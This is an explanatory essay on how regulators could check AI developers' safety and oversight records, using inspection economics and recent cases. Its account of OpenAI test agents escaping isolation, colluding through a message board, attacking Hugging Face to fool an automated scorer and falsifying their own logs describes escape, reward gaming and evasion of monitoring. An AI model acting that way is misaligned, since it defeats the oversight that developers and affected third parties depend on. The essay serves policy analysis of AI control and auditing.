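OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, and about half of their inspections follow a complaint or an accident. An AI regulator would also be unable to read most records, so it matters how it chooses which ones to read.

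Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have an oversight log, and 200 of the logs are false. The yearly chance of a serious accident is 2% for a system with a false log and 1% for one with a true log, so there will be about 12 accidents a year, four of them at systems with false logs. An inspector who reads only those 12 logs will miss the other 196 false ones and conclude that a third of all logs are false, when the real share is a fifth. To correct this estimate, the inspector would need to know how much more likely systems with false logs are to have a serious accident, which means inspecting systems that had no accident.

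If the inspector draws 100 of the 1,000 logs at random, about 20 will be false, with a margin of error of about eight either way. Of the three methods, only this one directly estimates how often records are false. If only 3% of all logs were false, the chance of drawing 100 true ones would be about 0.97^100, or 5%, so an inspector who finds no false logs can be fairly confident that the share is below 3%.

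These figures assume that the inspector recognises a false log when reading it. An inspector who spots only half of the false logs will report 10%. A lottery fixes the problem of which records get read, but it does not change d, which is why the repeat measurements in Gujarat mattered so much.

Under a lottery, most inspections also go to honest companies. Choosing by predicted risk wastes fewer. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have visited. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by visiting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most. Visiting those with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. OSHA had relied on past injury rates, but in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers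 point out that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is among the most dangerous today.

Risk predictions often rely on data from the firms themselves, so they are only as accurate as what those firms report. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing inspections by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses firms whose rates are low because their reports are inaccurate. This problem would be worse with oversight logs, because a regulator that predicted risk from companies' own accounts of their reviews would rate the companies that lied most skilfully as the safest.

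OSHA had two partial defences against this. According to Johnson and colleagues, it checked a random sample of employers' injury reports against their injury logs, and it added some workplaces that reported very low rates, or didn't respond, to its inspection list. The random checks found little misreporting, but employers wrote both documents, so the checks would miss an injury left out of both.

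A regulator can combine the methods by sending most inspectors where the risk looks highest and choosing the remaining cases at random. The random cases would show whether the risk predictions were accurate. Johnson and colleagues could test their targeting rules convincingly because OSHA had already assigned some inspections at random.

Inspecting after an accident has an advantage over the other two methods because the inspector knows that something went wrong and can keep looking until they find it, as Haddon-Cave did after the loss of the Nimrod. A good regulator would therefore still investigate accidents, but it shouldn't treat the records it reads afterwards as typical of other records.

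### Employees who report fraud

An employee can complain before any harm occurs, and may know things that no inspector could learn from the log. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined who had exposed frauds in large American companies. Employees revealed 19% of the cases, more than industry regulators (16%), auditors (14%), the media (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (6%). People whose job was to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened corporate oversight, and slightly more than half afterwards.

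A 2010 Whistleblower Network News report on the study's forthcoming journal version put the employees' share at 17% of 216 cases. Either way, the share covers only frauds that somebody exposed. If an equal number stayed hidden, employees revealed fewer than one in ten of all frauds. The study can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

Paying whistleblowers seems to help. Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government increased detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies but doesn't pay them. Rewards can't make employees report a problem they don't recognise, though. People who believed the Nimrod was safe, for example, had no reason to report it.

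### Cost, scarce experts and friendly inspectors

Independent inspection costs more than letting companies inspect themselves. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost $1,300 per factory, including some of what factories spent on reducing pollution, and produced benefits of $7,300. An OSHA inspection under the lottery programme cost the agency about $3,400. Inspecting a large AI developer would cost far more, because skilled engineers would need weeks to understand the company's systems. But even a $1 million inspection would equal only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year. Cost is a much stronger objection to inspecting a small firm that uses AI to sort job applications.

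The state can pass this cost on to companies. Norway's agency charged firms for their audits but decided who carried them out. The danger in Gujarat came from factories choosing their auditors and negotiating the fee. A compulsory charge paid into a common fund avoids both problems.

Inspectors will be harder to find than they were in Gujarat, where engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's measurement because standard tests exist for polluted water. No such test shows whether a reviewer understood a piece of code when they reviewed it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Planting errors in the code that reviewers receive would apply the same idea, but designing realistic errors would take expertise.

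Few people outside the leading AI companies have that expertise, and many of those who do have probably worked for one of the companies or might like to. Assigning auditors at random achieves less if only three firms are qualified. A new auditor would also spend much of the first year learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that it may be better to assign an auditor for several years when this kind of learning is expensive.

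Longer assignments give inspectors more time to adopt the company's view of itself. Max Bazerman and co-authors, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this claim, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory. An inspector who works beside an AI company's engineers for months and comes to admire them may sincerely believe what the engineers say about their reviews, and a flat fee won't prevent that.

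A second team that repeats some of the inspector's work could catch such a mistake, as long as it is independent of both the inspector and the company. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors, and their two-year experiment was too short to tell whether this would happen.

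## What happened when AI companies' safety claims were tested

OSHA and the researchers in Gujarat sent inspectors to places where nobody had complained, but AI regulators have mostly waited for a complaint or an accident. Three cases show the results: a New York City law on hiring software, a watchdog's complaint about an OpenAI model, and a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

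### New York City's hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish audits of some hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. The head of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, summarised its main duties in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

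The audit compares how often the software passes people of different sexes and races. If it passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb used in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers essentially decide for themselves whether their software meets that description. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if its score is the only factor in the decision, the most important one, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see the score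 next to each application can say that it was one factor among many.

An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, considers its software exempt, or is breaking the law. Too many employers have an innocent explanation for a missing audit for it to be treated as a sign of bad results. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

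In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed. The city had found one instance, so if all 17 were real violations, its detection rate was about 6%, even though the violations mostly concerned what employers had or hadn't published. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

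The city also had little to act on. It received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to take an "education-first approach". Employers obeying the law is not the best explanation for the low number of complaints.

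To complain, a rejected applicant has to know that software scored the application, know that a law covers it, and reach the right office. The state's auditors made 12 test calls about the law, and only three reached the right office. If employers unlawfully scored 10,000 applicants, 5% of them found out, 10% of those knew about the law, and 20% of those called, there would be ten calls. If a quarter of those got through, the city would hear from two or three people.

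The first of these steps is the worst, because an employer that breaks the law by not telling candidates about its software also keeps them from knowing they have something to complain about. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the city had the most trouble identifying violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or published an audit. The FDA can at least search a registry for trials with missing results, but New York has no equivalent list of employers that use hiring software.

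Mayuga also testified that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the law. That may explain why its own checks missed so much. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The group used documents that OpenAI had published, so it didn't have to wait for an insider or an accident. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

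OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report that accompanied the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the safeguards weren't required for GPT-5.3-Codex because it believed the model lacked this ability.

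Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

A critic must prove more on OpenAI's reading than on the Midas Project's. On the Midas Project's reading, a critic must show that OpenAI rated the model "high", which OpenAI itself announced, and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, a critic must also show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

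OpenAI's reading may still be what the framework originally meant. It makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. But a company that decides what a rule means when it wants to release a model faces much the same temptation as a researcher who picks a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. There would be less reason for suspicion if OpenAI had published the clarification months earlier, before it knew how the model would score.

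SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't cover the duty to follow a published framework. But a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required before deciding whether the company followed it. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires very little of companies, since they choose their own safety plan and can change it. This freedom also means that if only specific promises can lead to fines, a careful lawyer will make the next version of the plan vaguer.

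### The attack on Hugging Face

The third case began with real harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

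The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

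OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using the message board in a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The main attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July.

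The June alert is a real case comparable to the log entry "a reviewer approved this action at 14:02". A log could truthfully have recorded that trained staff investigated an alert and allowed the test to continue, since the staff did look into it and found the message board. But a reader who took that entry to mean the review would have caught a serious problem would have been wrong.

The warnings also did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An executive who said that month that OpenAI was closely supervising its tests might have sincerely believed it, as many people believed that the Nimrod was safe.

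### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

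California's later lawsuit gives a simpler version, in which OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's own account, its alert came first, but it needed Hugging Face's help to connect its agents to the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the attack while it was happening.

Hugging Face was in the same position as the honest counterparty in the Chilean tax experiments, because it had its own records of what the agents did and no reason to protect OpenAI. It published its account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's account the more technical of the two. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems, so it had no record of the warnings in May and June. Outsiders know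 about those warnings only because OpenAI disclosed them.

### An attack outside the reporting rules

OpenAI apparently had no duty under SB 53 to disclose the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is plausible because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. No deaths or injuries were reported, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion.

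The closest category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but wherever METR found them reasoning about the tampering, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer belonged to the developer, but would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on that model. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the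 market, but customers did not get that version. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report anything.

The American law applies to catastrophes and the European law to products, but this was a damaging test of an unreleased model. A month later, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they interviewed staff and worked with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

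The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI at first provided only about 285 transcripts. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a much larger set. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for each sender in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but matching them against each other is a much better test than asking the company whether anything is missing.

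OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, nearly all about the agents and what they did. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. METR didn't examine OpenAI's claims about its oversight, so a court can't use METR's report to determine whether those claims were true.

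METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR kept the right to describe the terms of its access. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes.

In an unusually frank disclosure, METR said it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Like the auditors in Gujarat, who wanted factories to hire them again, METR depends on the companies it investigates, though for access rather than fees.

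In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what they did. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The AI system being supervised can thus make a log false even if the company and all its reviewers are honest, a problem that tax inspectors and drug regulators rarely face.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed errors in these agents' analysis and found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. It found no sign that the agents doing the analysis had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

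### California's lawsuit

State officials used powers that don't depend on SB 53. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which is wrong if OpenAI's account is right, and shows how little information the officials had. OpenAI told Fox News that it took the questions seriously and was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee (Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

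Alabama then sent a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The state calls OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misleading. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

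The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the rest, and says the company answered state subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

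No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the company's detailed reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had dealt constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to share information (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI can reasonably defend its engineering by saying that other laboratories have the same problem. This is a weaker answer to the charge that it misled the public, because a company that knows a problem is common has more reason not to promise that it has the problem under control.

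"Constant oversight" is the state's paraphrase, and much will depend on what OpenAI actually promised. If it promised only to monitor its tests, it can show that its tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The state can reply that the agents continued after the first two. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A company could call such monitoring constant even if no person watched the agents.

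The state is suing under two laws that aren't specific to AI. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which are harms to rights that a whole community shares. The business practices law carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted one violation for each of a million users who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. That range is too wide to calculate how much the penalty would deter a company, though a cautious one might pay attention to the higher figure.

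The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order to end the practices it complains of. The order could matter more than the fines, which OpenAI could pay while continuing those practices. The state may also obtain the records it says OpenAI withheld, since a court can compel a defendant to produce evidence.

### Which links failed

New York's law relied on complaints to trigger investigations, which failed because the people affected mostly couldn't know they had something to complain about. More complaints alone would not have been enough, because the city missed so much when it did investigate. The Midas Project had no trouble starting an investigation or getting access to records, since OpenAI had published the documents it needed. But it couldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, because OpenAI could choose between two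 readings of that promise.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the triggers written for AI seem to have failed, and state officials had to use older laws. If California's account is right, access also failed, because OpenAI gave the state little that wasn't already public. The sanction remains untested. Even if California wins, the judgment will come long after the tests and be based on records that OpenAI kept and its agents had partly falsified.

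Disclosure worked better than any of these laws. The public learned about the warnings in May and June because OpenAI reported them, and OpenAI let METR read transcripts that no law required it to share. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, when admitting to a smaller incident probably harmed them less.

OpenAI's first admission, on 21 July, was less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face already had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that an offender will confess when exposure is almost certain, and staying quiet would have gained OpenAI very little. The incidents that no victim had noticed are a better test of its candour. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it later admitted to the state. Some of the others may have been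 trivial or still under investigation.

Outsiders had no good way to discover the larger number. METR had documented 44 incidents at all the major developers combined, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California got a count nearly twice as large from a single company once it had the legal power to ask, although the two totals aren't strictly comparable because METR's includes some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as faking results.

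The lawsuit may discourage other AI companies from disclosing safety problems. California's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own admissions, including one from October that agents working inside the company could switch off monitoring. A company that had kept quiet about the same problems would have given the state much less to quote. Unless companies are penalized for staying silent, their lawyers could reasonably advise them to publish less.

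## How laboratory safety records could be made checkable

OpenAI and other AI laboratories keep records of approvals, monitoring alerts, safety test results and incidents, and publish statements that they follow their own frameworks. An inspector could check part of each against evidence the laboratory doesn't control, but would have to trust the laboratory for the rest.

### What an inspector could check

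Approvals are the easiest to check, since an outside sign-in service or a customer may be able to confirm them. Dividing a reviewer's working time by the number of approvals can also show whether a real review was possible, though having enough time doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully. For example, a reviewer who approved 300 changes in an eight-hour day had an average of 96 seconds for each.

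A record of monitoring alerts should show what set off each alert, who looked into it and what they decided. If an agent attacked somebody else's system, the victim's records can show when the attack happened, and therefore whether the laboratory noticed in time. It is harder to check for alerts that should have gone off but didn't. A month without alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was too weak to detect misbehavior. Outsiders could read a random sample of the agents' transcripts and count the serious events that the monitor missed. That would measure how well the monitor works, but it wouldn't show whether staff were right to dismiss an alert. Even a perfect record of OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue would not settle whether that decision was reasonable.

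Outsiders can repeat safety tests if they have access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors test one system, usually for a few weeks, and accept most of what the company says without checking it. At the next, they spend months rerunning a sample of the company's own tests, reading samples of its logs, and checking that the model they examine is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues expect this second level of audit to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in systems outside the sample. Even a rerun that gives the same result can't show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

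When an incident has victims, inspectors can compare incident reports with the victims' records. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's proposed extension of SB 53 would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing such incidents anyway. The takeover that staff discovered on 5 July affected one of OpenAI's own services, so the extension might not have covered it. For incidents like that, employees may be the only independent source.

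A company's claim that it follows its framework is only as checkable as the framework itself. Auditors can read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff from different teams to see whether their accounts match. But Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague, which leaves auditors little to verify. An auditor can also examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, a mistake the researchers call "portfolio blindness". For example, an audit of the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's customers used would not have covered any of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

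### Fingerprints lodged with an outsider

A laboratory that stores its own log can rewrite it after an accident. Sending a copy to an outsider every day would rule this out, but the copy might contain trade secrets. The laboratory can instead send a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no practical way to work back from the string to the file.

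Each night, the laboratory would run the program on that day's log together with the previous night's fingerprint, and send the new fingerprint to a regulator, which would record the date. After an accident, an inspector would ask for the log, run the same program and compare the fingerprints. If somebody had added an approval to the log a week late, the fingerprints would differ. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, nobody could quietly replace an earlier day's log either.

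A matching fingerprint proves only that the log hasn't changed since the night the fingerprint was lodged. If a reviewer approved a change at 14:02 without reading it, the misleading entry would still get a valid fingerprint. A laboratory could also write an honest log and a flattering one, lodge a fingerprint of each, and decide later which log to produce, so the regulator would have to accept only one fingerprint a day from each laboratory. Somebody would also have to keep a copy of the log, because a fingerprint can't restore a deleted one.

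Fingerprints would still prevent the easiest kind of lie, in which a laboratory waits for an accident and then invents the one approval it needs. A laboratory that wanted to lie would have to fake approvals routinely, before it knew which action would go wrong, and hope that nobody looked.

Fingerprints would also help against the kind of tampering that METR found AI agents had done after the Hugging Face attack. A program that the agents can't reach could fingerprint their records every few seconds. This would expose later changes, but not entries that an agent falsified when writing them. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging of a company's whole infrastructure for their highest level of audit, which they thought might be feasible by late 2027. Fingerprinting a single approval log is much simpler, and laboratories could start now.

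### Test plans written before the results

A laboratory could also register its plan for a safety test before running it, as drug companies do for clinical trials. The plan would include the model version, the number of attempts the model gets, the tools it can use, the score that counts as dangerous, and what the laboratory will do if the model reaches that score.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A laboratory that runs the test five times and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of reporting that the model passed. If the laboratory commits in its plan to running the test five times and publishing every result, outsiders will notice when four are missing.

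A plan filed in advance might also have shortened the argument over whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had listed the indirect tests it would rely on and the scores that would count, critics could have checked its conclusion against that list.

A company could still run the test privately, see the result, and only then lodge a plan. Records of its computing use might reveal the earlier test, but Brundage and colleagues say that accounting for computing use is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust. Even a plan lodged before any testing can set an easy pass mark, although if the plan is public, critics can object before the company releases the model.

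### Errors planted in reviewers' work

Someone has to plant mistakes in what reviewers check to find out whether they catch them, because neither fingerprints nor test plans show this. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

At an AI laboratory, an outside tester would write faulty code changes that look like the work of the company's agents. The company's software would mix these into the reviewers' queue and block any faulty change that a reviewer approved from reaching the live system. The tester would have to count both the faulty changes that reviewers caught and the sound ones they rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

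Ten planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who reads nothing, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times. Measuring what share of errors reviewers catch takes more planted errors. If they catch 60 of 100, their true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

Planting errors for reviewers to find is the most direct way to test the claim that a review would have caught an error if there had been one. But it measures reviewers' average performance and can't show that a particular review was careful. Someone who catches 90% of errors may still have been distracted during that review. The result also applies only to the kinds of error that the tester thought of planting. Testers can't measure whether reviewers would notice a type of fault that nobody understands well enough to write a realistic example of.

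Laboratories that use AI systems as monitors could test them on thousands of planted errors at little cost. However, models can sometimes recognise a test, so a monitor might do better on planted errors than on real ones.

### Rebuilding one decision

An inspector can also pick one entry in a log and ask the laboratory to produce everything behind it. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, calls this a "proof drill" in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026). The company has to assemble a short file with four kinds of record:

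- a timestamped trail from the input to the final action, including any human edits
- the model version, instructions and settings in force at the time
- the main inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the name of the person responsible, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk.

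For the 14:02 entry, the file should include the code as the reviewer saw it. The inspector could then ask another engineer to review the same code. If that engineer found an obvious fault within minutes, this would be some evidence that the original reviewer hadn't looked.

Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not proof of wrongdoing. That seems right, because an honest company may have kept poor records. The company would then have to fix the problem and go through another drill.

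A successful drill proves little if the company chose the case. Even if the inspector draws the case at random, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the problem at a laboratory that can't reconstruct 10% of its decisions. Thirty drills have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. A company could also invent a file in 72 hours, especially with AI to write it. Fingerprints lodged on the day of the decision would expose a file written after the request.

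### The $2 million example again

In the earlier example, a company saved $2 million a year by faking its reviews. With a 1% yearly chance of harm, a 50% chance of inspection after harm and a 30% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter it was about $1.33 billion.

If inspectors instead read a random 5% of all companies' logs each year, the company's chance of exposure would be 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, and the necessary fine would fall to $2 million / 0.015, or about $133 million. If fingerprints, planted errors and proof drills also raised the detection probability to 90%, a fine of about $44 million would be enough. The last column of the table uses a fine of $600 million, which is 3% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

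| When inspectors read the log | Detection probability | Yearly chance of exposure | Fine needed to deter | Expected cost of a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After harm only | 30% | 0.15% | $1.33 billion | $900,000 |
| After harm only | 90% | 0.45% | $444 million | $2.7 million |
| Random 5% only | 30% | 1.5% | $133 million | $9 million |
| Random 5% only | 90% | 4.5% | $44 million | $27 million |

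With detection at 30%, a company that skips the reviews faces an average fine of $900,000 if inspectors come only after harm. That is less than the $2 million it saves, so the $600 million fine doesn't deter it. Under random inspection, the same fine costs it $9 million on average, so paying for the reviews is cheaper.

These inputs are all illustrative, and the comparison is sensitive to the chance of harm. If harm occurred in 10% of years instead of 1%, inspection after harm would deter exactly as well as the 5% random inspection. Random inspection has the greatest advantage where accidents are rare.

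An inspector could also visit every laboratory and draw a few entries from each log. If a company had faked all its reviews, its sample would certainly include false entries. If the inspector had even a 5% chance of recognising each one, 50 entries would expose the company 92% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. But if every false entry looks exactly like a true one, reading 50 is no better than reading one.

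Illinois's annual audits will make inspection certain, but its maximum fines are only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If auditors exposed 90% of false logs and a court counted each log as one violation, the company would expect to pay $900,000 for the first false log and would still profit. It would have a financial reason to stop only after a first violation, when the expected fine would rise to $2.7 million.

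### Lower penalties for prompt confession

Random inspection would also make it easier to reward companies that report their own false records. The penalty for a company that confesses has to be smaller than the one it could expect if it stayed silent, but larger than what it saved by falsifying the records, so that it can't profit by lying and then confessing.

With the $600 million fine, 30% detection and inspection only after harm, a company looking one year ahead expects silence to cost $900,000, so no penalty can be both below that cost and above $2 million. Randomly inspecting 5% of logs raises the expected cost to $9 million, and a $4 million penalty would then meet both conditions. The offer should end when the company learns that inspectors have chosen its log, because they may then find the falsehood anyway.

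The discount would have to bind other prosecutors too. California is suing OpenAI under general business law and quoting the company's own admissions, so a discount under SB 53 alone would give little protection to a company in the same position. Victims should still be able to claim damages, or companies could confess to avoid paying for harm. A confession proves only that the company's other account was false, and a company might admit to something minor to look candid.

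### Who would hire the auditors

In Gujarat, auditors became much more truthful under reforms that stopped factories from choosing and paying them. No current American rule stops AI developers from choosing and paying their auditors.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House accord, released on 29 September, that calls for outside assessment of their safeguards. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

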